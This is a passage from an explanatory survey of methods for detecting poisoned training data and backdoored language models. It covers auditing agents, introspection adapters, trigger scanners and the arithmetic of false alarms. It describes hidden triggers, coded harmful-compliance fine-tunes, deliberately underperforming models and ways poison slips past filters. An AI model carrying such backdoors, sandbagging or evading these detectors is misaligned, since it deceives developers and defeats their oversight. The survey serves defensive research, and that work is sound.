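where "chosen" and "rejected" show whether the features are active in each response. A large positive Δ means that the data rewards those features more on this subject than elsewhere. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen responses may be longer in general, which makes many features more active. The team kept only results that pointed the same way in both halves of the data, then had a language model describe each group in words.

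Suppose that, in answers about lighthouses, the chosen response mentions a drink 30% more often than the rejected one, compared with 1% more often in the rest of the data. The combination of lighthouses and drinks would rank highly, and a person or an auditing agent (an AI system that investigates a dataset) could read the examples and notice the mentions of tea. But the features represent concepts that the model already knows, so there might be a feature for tea but probably not one for Marrowby.

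The team tested its predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset used for the Olmo 3 models, and measuring which features became more common in the model's answers. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes. A version that groups examples by prompt instead of by response explained 58%. Many of its groups each contained only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably. The method could miss a small poisoning campaign for the same reason, although a backdoor can work with less than 0.1% of the data.

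The method also found a problem that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had planted. Some pairs in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and models trained on them refused fewer harmful requests than before. Other groups of pairs rewarded questionable fan fiction and flattering answers to people with speculative theories of physics.

A pattern can be hard to remove even after it has been found. The team filtered out the fan-fiction examples, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the previous training stage's data. A developer who finds a suspicious pattern in one dataset therefore also needs to check datasets from earlier stages.

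### Judging examples by the pattern they share

A few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, so they usually have to repeat something. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to filter collections of images paired with text. An attacker can make each pair look plausible, but avoiding repetition may weaken the attack.

TraceGuard uses existing models to turn every image and every text into a vector, so the developer doesn't have to train on the suspect data. It then compares each pair with its neighbours. One of its six measures is

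support = average similarity between this text and the texts of the 10 most similar images

An image-caption pair has low support if, for example, the photograph shows a lighthouse and the caption is about tea, while similar photographs have captions about the sea. A second measure starts from similar texts and compares their images. Two more detect other disagreements between the image's neighbours and the text's neighbours. The fifth is how common the pair's most repeated phrase is across the dataset, and the sixth is how much the support rises when one phrase is deleted.

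An honest pair can be unusual on any of these measures, so TraceGuard looks for agreement. It combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in their top 10%. It then has to decide how much to remove without knowing how much poison there is. For each possible share p of the dataset, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count among the selected pairs minus the average among the rest. It starts with the share that gives the largest value of

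p × (c − 2)

If c is 3.6 for the top 5%, 3.1 for the top 10% and 2.4 for the top 20%, the results are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.08, so the method selects the top 10%. It may then replace this selection with a better-defined group, such as all the pairs that contain an uncommon phrase found in many of the selected pairs.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 5.4%. The competing method with the highest recall, which uses a vision-language model to check whether each image matches its text, caught 46.9% of the poison and wrongly flagged 23.0% of the clean pairs. In one attack that kept individual pairs plausible, TraceGuard caught all of the poison and the competing method caught none. Choosing how much to remove from each dataset also mattered. In tests of five attacks, the attacks still succeeded 59% to 100% of the time when a fixed 5% was removed,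 compared with at most 3.2% with the full method.

The tests covered only images paired with text. Instructions and responses also come in pairs, so a similar comparison might work on them, though nobody has yet shown that it does. It might reveal, for example, that requests containing "before the weekend" get rhyming answers while similar requests without the phrase do not.

High recall did not always stop an attack. For one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack success rate after training was 94%, about the same as without the filter. Removing all the poison lowered it to under 2%. In a test of another attack at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5%, and many backdoors need far less than 5%. Attackers who knew how the filter worked could also reduce its recall to 13% in one case, which raised their success rate after filtering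 from less than 2% to 16%.

TraceGuard also removes data from clean datasets. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean single-source datasets and 20% of the data in a clean mixture of sources, so a developer can't treat its removals as evidence that anyone attacked the data.

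## How much poison do the detectors catch, and at what cost in false alarms?

Nearly all the examples in a poisoned dataset are clean, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag far more clean examples than poisoned ones. TraceGuard's losses of clean data might be acceptable in a filter that reliably stopped attacks.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has 50,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 400 poisoned examples and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the 49,500 clean examples, or 2,475, so 400 of the 2,875 flagged examples are poisoned, a precision of about 14%. The table compares this with the same detector's results on 100 million web documents, 250 of them poisoned.

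| | Fine-tuning dataset | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Poisoned | 500 | 250 |
| Poisoned and caught | 400 | 200 |
| Poisoned and missed | 100 | 50 |
| Clean but flagged | 2,475 | about 5,000,000 |
| Precision | 14% | 0.004% |

The detector's error rates are the same in both columns. Precision differs because poison is much rarer in the web corpus:

poisoned / clean among flagged examples = (poisoned / clean in the data) × (recall / false positive rate)

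When a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags an example, the odds that the example is poisoned rise by a factor of 80 / 5 = 16. The fine-tuning dataset has one poisoned example for every 99 clean ones, so the flagged examples include 16 poisoned ones for every 99 clean ones. The web corpus has one poisoned document for every 400,000 clean ones, so the flagged documents include one poisoned document for every 25,000 clean ones. For half of the flagged web documents to be poisoned at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about two in a million.

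How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Reviewing all five million at a minute each would take one person about 42 years, at 2,000 hours a year. Deleting them all unread would remove only 5% of the corpus, far less than ordinary quality filters remove. It would leave 50 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. In the fine-tuning dataset, deletion would leave 100 poisoned examples, slightly more than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for their language-switching backdoor. So the detector might fail to stop an attack on the fine-tuning dataset but stop one on the web corpus, despite its very low precision there.

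Deletion has drawbacks, because false alarms may fall mostly on certain kinds of text, as they did with C4's blocklist. It also doesn't help a fine-tuning service decide whether to refuse a customer.

Lamerton and Roger measured how precision falls as poison gets rarer in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Their poison taught a model to encourage extreme actions that would help one politician. They mixed it with ordinary conversations in three proportions and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

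| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The judge gave its top rating to two clean conversations each time, so precision fell when there was less poison to find. The counts are tiny, but they suggest a false positive rate of about 2% and a recall of perhaps 40%.

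Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when the judge flags three conversations. But at the same error rates, in a dataset of a million conversations with 0.1% poison, the judge would flag about 400 conversations correctly and 20,000 falsely.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, took the position of a fine-tuning service that must decide whether to release a customer's finished model. Their detector is an auditing agent, a language model that investigates the job with a set of tools and then gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could use up to six tools:

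- read examples from the dataset, one at a time
- request a summary of the whole dataset, which another model writes in sections
- put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and count the harmful answers
- run that benchmark in a modified form, for example with a system prompt copied from the training data
- write and run Python code

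The test had eight malicious fine-tunes, all of which made a model give harmful answers in some circumstances. Two worked through a special system prompt and two through coded messages. Two used insecure code, one of them with a trigger. One used number lists from a misaligned teacher model, as in subliminal learning, and the last used an ordinary dataset of which only 1% was malicious. Of the five benign fine-tunes, two used general instruction datasets, one used a dataset on proteins and disease, one used a dataset in Kashmiri, and one used the educational version of the insecure code.

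All the malicious datasets had passed the checks in OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of them. In the dataset with 1% poison, it flagged some ordinary examples and none of the malicious ones.

The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones. The researchers then set a threshold on the risk score and counted the malicious audits at or above it.

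| Tools | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions, benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
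| Data, questions, modified benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions, modified benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught poisoning in 56.2% of audits with the best set of tools and in 23.1% when it only read the data. It scores each job as a whole, not individual examples, so the service cannot tell from a high score which examples to remove.

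AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious audit scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. By this measure, reading the data alone (0.849) was better than using the largest set of tools (0.811), although it caught less than half as much at a 1% false positive rate. The result at the 1% rate is the one to look at, because a detector in daily use sees harmless material far more often than attacks (*Passing the Test You Trained On*, a 2026 study of prompt-injection detectors).

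Questioning the models without seeing the training data was almost useless, because most of the malicious models behaved normally unless prompted in the right way, which the agent learned from the data. In one audit, the agent worked out a letter-substitution code from three training examples, then sent a harmful request in that code to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model could not decode it, but the fine-tuned model complied.

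### Which attacks were hardest to catch

The number lists had the lowest detection rate. When the agent did catch them, it was often by luck. It wrongly suspected that the repeated instruction to reply only with numbers was a jailbreak, tried it with harmful requests, and got harmful answers.

Sparse poison was also hard to catch from the data alone. An agent that reads 20 random examples from a dataset with 1% poison has about an 18% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The summary tool solved much of this problem by covering every example. Messages hidden in ordinary-looking verse were harder to detect than letter substitution, because the agent had to track word positions over long passages.

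With all the tools and the 1% setting, the agent caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits. The backdoor in the insecure code received some of the highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues suspect Claude had read about "sleeper agents", the name researchers use for models with such backdoors. The trigger was also an obvious marker. They think the agent might miss triggers based on meaning, such as a mention of a lighthouse.

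### Why more tools did not always help

At a 1% false positive rate, adding the summary to the modified benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, and then adding Python raised it to 56.2%. Python can decode messages, but the small number of benign audits probably explains more of that increase. There were 100, so only one false alarm was allowed. If two or three benign audits get the highest possible score, no threshold can exclude them without also excluding most of the malicious audits. With no false alarms allowed, even the best set of tools caught only 6.2%.

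One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true rate of anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The uncertainty is even greater than that because the audits covered only five datasets. The researchers chose the threshold using the same benign audits on which they measured the false-alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* notes that this favours a detector, since a real service has to choose its threshold in advance.

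A more substantial reason is that an agent with more tools is better at finding faults in any model, including a benign one. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary instruction data can also weaken refusals. The agent also gave the protein data high scores because it mistook it for false medical information. A capable auditor may even jailbreak a harmless model and then blame the training. In the Kashmiri case, the agent was right that the model had become less safe and wrong only about the customer's intent. A service might want to know about the weakness anyway.

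Combining several audits reduced the errors. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits in which agents could only read the data and question the models, then gave the reports to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. This panel caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit of this kind took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. With ten audits and a final agent, the panel would presumably cost more than $10 per job.

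Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent would catch five or six of the malicious jobs and also flag about 100 from honest customers. People could review that many jobs, but about 95% of them would be innocent.

All the tools that supply evidence, except the dataset reader and the summary, need a fine-tuned model to test, so they can't run until after training. A fine-tuning service can accept this because it can still withhold the model after spending $120 on training. A developer who used the same method to find poison after pre-training would already have spent the entire training budget.

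The detection rate also depends on which model does the auditing. When given the data and allowed to question the models, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at the 1% setting, compared with 20.3% for Claude. A smaller Qwen model gave benign jobs suitably low scores but could not get the malicious models to misbehave. Today's models are much more capable than any of these, so the same agent would probably now catch more attacks and also find more faults in honest customers' models.

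### Models that report on themselves

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe what fine-tuning has taught it. They start with hundreds of copies of one model, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. They then train a single add-on that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour, and attach it to a new fine-tuned model whose behaviour they want to discover.

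The team tested the add-on with nine models that answered harmful requests written in code. A summarising program reduced each model's statements to five guesses. One of the five was correct in 57.8% of runs on average, and in at least one run for seven of the nine models. The models reported that they would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the code.

That figure of 57.8% is not comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the add-on had five guesses at a model that certainly had a hidden behaviour, and no false positive rate is given. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are common, because a model without any of the trained behaviours tends to claim one of them anyway. In a test on two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of their statements reported something like deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8% of the statements from models with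 other hidden behaviours.

Results also vary greatly between models. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the add-on on eight fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model, including a control with no hidden behaviour. The add-on reported the behaviour at rates ranging from zero to 100%.

This kind of variation also appears in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, trained in several ways, for comparing auditing tools. Tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on the others, so a test that uses only one training method can make a tool look more reliable than it is. Agents also sometimes failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had given them. With ten guesses per investigation, an agent using Shenoy's add-on identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its investigations, compared with 53% for the next best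 tool.

### The limit of single-example checks

Better agents and judges will not remove every error, because some poisoned examples are also perfectly good clean examples. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest source produces example x, and Q(x) the probability that the attacker does. For any check that judges examples one at a time,

recall − false positive rate ≤ ½ × sum over all x of |Q(x) − P(x)|

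The right side is 1 if the attacker's examples never resemble honest ones, and 0 if the attacker produces the same examples with the same probabilities as honest people do. In the second case, recall equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so catching 80% of the poison would mean discarding 80% of the clean data.

Subtle poison usually lies in between. Suppose somebody planted 296 of the 300 rhyming answers to "before the weekend" requests in the earlier example. A check that flags all 10,000 rhymes in the dataset would catch them, but only 3% of its flags would be correct. A dataset-level check that finds the link between the phrase and the rhymes could flag just those 300, and about 99% of its flags would be correct. A single-example check could do as well if it were given the phrase, but finding the phrase requires looking at the rest of the dataset.

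The examples that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected from a real dataset are an even clearer case, because a check that rejected one of them would also have to reject it from the original dataset.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning services cannot rely on checking examples individually, because an attack can consist entirely of natural and harmless ones. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), none of the main filters flagged more than about 6% of one kind of poison, which was close to the rate at which they flagged clean data, although similar filters caught all of some older kinds. In the September 2026 test on crowdsourced data, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the detector with the best F1 score (0.378) caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of its flags were correct.

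Looking at the whole dataset helps, but detectors still need assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without some assumption about how clean data is structured, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. A planted link between lighthouses and tea has the same form as the real link between checkmate and chess. Every detector therefore assumes something about poison, for example that it forms a small cluster or contains a rare phrase. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and build a detector that is guaranteed to work when this is true. Several hundred poisoned articles in a large corpus might not produce a feature that strong.

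### Where detection works

Detectors do much better when poison is openly harmful, repeats something unusual, or changes the model greatly. The attacks that TraceGuard caught with high recall targeted image-text pairs and left some kind of repetition. A defender can detect a large change in the model even without seeing the training data.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for such changes by comparing a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The poison in their tests made a model insert a chosen word, sentence or type of thing whenever it did a particular task, such as writing a short verse. The task took the place of a trigger. Their method has four steps:

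1. Give both models prompts from 141 tasks, and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next token.
2. Choose the three tasks on which the two models differ most.
3. Collect answers from both models on those tasks, and look for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original model's.
4. Report poisoning if any of these appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

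The first step uses a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' probabilities and m is their average, the divergence is

½ × sum of p log(p / m) + ½ × sum of q log(q / m)

The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If one model gives two possible words 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.15, using base-2 logarithms.

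Each poisoned model was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and flagged one of 30 clean models. The attack succeeded in 53 of the poisoned models, meaning that the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, and the method identified the right task for 45 of them. Most of the attacks it missed fell below that threshold. This is encouraging for a defender, though an attacker might be satisfied with a brand that appears in 30% of answers.

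The comparison with the original model was essential. Without it, and with the right task given in advance, the last two steps flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Checking all 141 tasks instead of three was no better, since it flagged 21 clean models. Each additional task gives a harmless phrase another chance to recur, much as each additional tool gave the auditing agent another way to find fault with a benign model.

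The method also depends on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It could find Marrowby's backdoor only if one of the tasks involved both tea and lighthouses. It did worse when the training data was more varied. When the team retrained 12 models with 40 or 100 ordinary tasks instead of 20, correct reports fell from 8 to at most 2. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but took 3.3 times as much computing in the last two steps.

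Another method examines how training changes a model's parameters. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports that training a model to comply with harmful requests leaves a recognisable pattern in these changes. When 5% of the training was harmful, a score based on this pattern separated harmful from benign models with an AUROC of 0.995, and at 10% it separated them perfectly. The method compares each model with reference models from known training runs. It is therefore well suited to finding customers who train away refusals, because this aim is familiar and a defender can prepare examples of it.

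### Do the tests resemble real attacks?

Most of these tests contain far more poison than a real dataset probably would. The lowest share that Lamerton and Roger tried was 3.125%, and Sun's team used between 1% and 5%. The gibberish backdoor needed a far smaller share. In the auditing test, 8 of the 13 fine-tunes were malicious, whereas a real service presumably has thousands of honest customers for every attacker. Precision measured in these tests won't carry over to a setting with less poison, though recall and false positive rates can.

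Researchers also choose which attacks to include. Egler's team took eight from published work and confirmed that each one succeeded before testing the auditing agent on it. This makes the test fair, since catching an attack that does nothing has little value. But because the attacks were published, the agent's training data may include descriptions of them, an advantage the agent would not have against a new attack.

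The false-alarm rate also depends on which benign fine-tunes are tested. Two of the five, the Kashmiri text and the educational insecure code, were deliberately difficult, so an average customer's data might cause fewer false alarms. But five datasets can't represent the range of what customers upload, which includes the film dialogue and violent material that led Azure to refuse some files.

The tests also leave out some kinds of harm. The auditing agent had instructions to check whether the model refused harmful requests and whether it gave harmful answers to innocent ones. An agent could read Marrowby's articles, notice the tea, ask both models about lighthouses, and still give the job a risk score of 1, because recommending tea is not dangerous. The agent's detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch bias, advertising or propaganda. A service could change the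 instructions, but it would then have to decide how much enthusiasm for a product is suspicious.

Real attackers may also be less skilled than researchers. The known attempts are mostly public campaigns whose organisers explained what they were doing, such as Poison Fountain and the absurd stories on r/poisonAI. A careful attacker wouldn't announce the attack, so the public record probably over-represents clumsy attempts. Nobody has published a real training dataset in which investigators found deliberate poison, confirmed that it changed a model, and labelled the poisoned examples. Until someone does, researchers can measure recall only on poison that researchers made.

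## How can developers combine these checks?

A developer can't know how much real poison any one detector would catch, so it makes sense to use several that detect different signs. Suppose two checks each have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the developer removes everything that either one flags. If their errors are unrelated, they miss 16% of the poison (0.4 × 0.4) and wrongly flag 9.75% of the clean examples. But if both miss the same fluent, poisoned articles, they still miss 40%. Adding a second quality filter to the first therefore helps less than adding a different kind of check.

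The table sets out a reasonable order. Cheap checks come early, so that the expensive ones have less data to process.

| Step | Signs it can catch | What remains for later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Record the origin | Many new accounts or sites posting at once | Poison from a source with a good record |
| Fix the version with hashes | A file that changed after collection | Poison that was already in the file |
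| Cheap filters | Gibberish, near copies, odd characters, known bad sites | Fluent, original text |
| Guardrail classifier | Openly harmful requests and answers | Insecure code, bias, harmless-looking text |
| Dataset-level checks | A phrase or subject that goes with one kind of response | Deciding whether the link is innocent |
| Human review of a sample | A pattern with no good explanation | Whether the pattern would change a model |
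| Small trial training run | A change in behaviour when the suspect data is included | Behaviour that only a larger model learns |
| Tests of the finished model | Weaker refusals, unsafe code, a favoured brand | Backdoors whose trigger nobody tries |

### A laboratory building a web corpus

A laboratory can save each document's address, crawl date and hash when it collects the document. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so hashes for the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would take up about 310 gigabytes, much less than the text itself.

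*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends recording changes in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should cancel the run and audit the data.

For web crawls, the NSA suggests looking for consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker with one site, but it might not stop the Pravda network, which had about 150. If developers applied the same check to text, it would also remove true information that only one site has published.

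The laboratory should count near copies before it deletes them. If a filter finds 400 versions of an article and keeps one, later checks can't reveal that somebody posted it 400 times. A check that uses less compute than the guardrail classifier can then select which documents go to the classifier, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

Among the dataset-level checks, counting takes the fewest resources at this scale. The laboratory could list the names that became much more common between two crawls, then check whether the increase came from a few sites or a few days. Reviewers should read documents from these suspicious groups rather than a random sample, which would probably miss the poisoned documents. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of containing one.

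A trial run on a random sample has the same problem. One per cent of that corpus would contain two or three poisoned documents, too few to plant even the gibberish backdoor. A better trial trains one model on every document in a suspicious group, mixed with a modest amount of ordinary text, and another on the ordinary text alone. Both models need some fine-tuning before the comparison, since the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was much stronger after fine-tuning. If the two models behave alike, the group may still be poisoned, because a small model may be unable to learn the behaviour.

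The comparison should cover more than accuracy. NIST describes an early method that rejects a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate, but Marrowby's articles would probably not affect accuracy. The final tests can then focus on whatever looked suspicious earlier, for example by asking the finished model about tea in prompts with and without a mention of a lighthouse.

### A company fine-tuning on bought or contributed data

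A company that buys its data can ask suppliers for an anonymous contributor number for each example and, if a model wrote the example, the names of that model and the base model it was built from. The company should hash each file on delivery and check the hash just before training. The NSA also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version. Signatures reveal when an intruder has replaced a file, but not when a dishonest supplier has poisoned the data before signing it.

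A dataset of tens of thousands of examples, rather than billions, is small enough for the company to run a guardrail classifier on every instruction and response. The company can also search for links between phrases and responses, or measure how the data shifts a model along known trait directions.

Labeling each example with its contributor's number makes human review more useful. Suppose 100 people each wrote 500 examples, and one of them poisoned 50. Reviewers who read 2,000 examples would see two poisoned ones on average, whether they chose at random or read 20 from each person. But if they read 20 from each person, any poisoned examples they saw would be in the same batch, where a reviewer is far more likely to notice what they share. That batch has about a 60% chance of containing at least two.

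Trial runs are also cheap enough to repeat. A company with four suppliers can fine-tune once on all the data and once without each supplier's data. These five jobs would cost about $600 at the average price that Egler and colleagues report. If Marrowby disappears from the answers only when one particular supplier's data is left out, the company knows to inspect that data. The method fails if two suppliers each provide enough poison to produce the effect alone, because Marrowby still appears when either one is left out.

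The company has to repeat the screening whenever it adds data. NIST lists three early cases of real poisoning, and all involved systems that kept learning from new input: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Microsoft took Tay down after less than 24 hours of conversations with users.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold on a detector's score catches more poison but removes more clean data. If every missed example does the same amount of damage, the total cost is

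cost = (poisoned examples missed × cost of a miss) + (clean examples lost × cost of replacing one)

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned. A miss costs $50 and a clean example costs $2 to replace.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Poison missed | Clean examples lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 25 | 9,900 | $21,050 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 100 | 2,475 | $9,950 |
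| High | 50% | 1% | 250 | 495 | $13,490 |

A backdoor's damage isn't proportional to the number of poisoned examples, so the medium threshold may be the wrong choice even though it looks best. Suppose that 50 poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, roughly as in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, and that fewer do nothing. The medium threshold then loses 2,475 clean examples without preventing the backdoor. The high threshold also fails to prevent it, but costs less. Only the low threshold prevents the attack. It costs $18,810 more in lost data than the high threshold, so it is worth using if the backdoor would do more damage than that.

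The company also doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the data. If the chance is 1%, the backdoor would have to cost about $1.9 million to justify the low threshold. The company could keep most of the clean examples by reviewing the flagged ones instead of deleting them, but only if reviewers can recognise the poison. The low threshold flags 10,375 examples, which would take about 173 hours to read at a minute each.

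A laboratory building a web corpus can usually afford a lower threshold, because it already discards most of what it crawls.

### What to ask a vendor

The most useful figure is recall on kinds of attack that the vendor did not use to build or adjust the detector. The vendor should report it with the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags everything has 100% recall. The size of the test also matters, since a detector that catches 80 of 100 poisoned examples could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from 71% to 87% on that kind of poison.

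The false positive rate depends on the data, so the customer should measure it on its own trusted examples. If the detector flags none of 3,000 of them, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. The customer also needs separate results for each language in its data, since Llama Guard 3 did worse outside English and NVIDIA recommends its poison classifier only for English.

Customers should also ask who can read the data they upload, how long the vendor keeps it, and whether the vendor trains its own models on it. Having the vendor return a cleaned file gives somebody another chance to alter the data. Customers can guard against this by hashing each example before the upload and confirming afterwards that the vendor only removed examples.

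The NSA wants dataset curators and model providers to supply evidence that their filters work, such as test results. It also advises customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the dataset contains no "known compromised data". Test results are more useful, because a supplier who has never checked for poison could honestly sign that certificate.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's catalogue lists the most detection methods, including outlier detection, clustering, trigger reconstruction and inspection of the trained model. According to the catalogue, most of these methods were built for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and methods that clean the training data work less well when there is little poison. NIST warns that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". The catalogue does not specify which methods developers should use or what recall they should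 aim for.

One defence on NIST's list works without finding the poison. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their outputs by vote. If an attacker's 250 documents were scattered across ten parts, each model would be trained on about 25, too few for the gibberish backdoor. But each model would also have only a tenth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

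The NSA guidance is more detailed about provenance, hashes and signatures. It mentions anomaly detection, filtering and deduplication, but says that for web-scale data it is "impractical to prescribe precise methods". It recommends that organisations avoid web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it.

Two parts of the NSA's advice are less helpful against subtle poison. The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attack needed. The NSA also treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a slow one as ordinary drift, but a backdoor may not change performance at all.

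Unlike the American guidance, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law. As published in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, though it does not name any method of detection. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but an ordinary chatbot would not normally be one.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for other high-risk systems start in August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and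 only provided more time.

### Scanning the finished model

Someone who downloads a model often can't see its training data, but can still scan the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It makes use of the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poison, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs using different sampling settings.
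2. Find fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction.
4. Try the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model connects the rest of the prompt with the fragment, and it tends to be low for a trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, so it falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. The last term falls when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

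The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. It often succeeded without finding the whole trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since the true rate could be as high as about 20%. If the rate were 2% and one in 1,000 models on a sharing site had a backdoor, only about 4% of the flagged models would be backdoored. Backdoors may be even rarer than that. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model.

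Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it to check a model they reach only through an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences. The tests used fixed strings as triggers, whereas Marrowby's trigger is a subject, which people can mention in many different words.

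Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a model whose trigger depended on meaning. In their own method, they train a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how much the two still differ on other prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor, so the difference should be largest on prompts close to the trigger.

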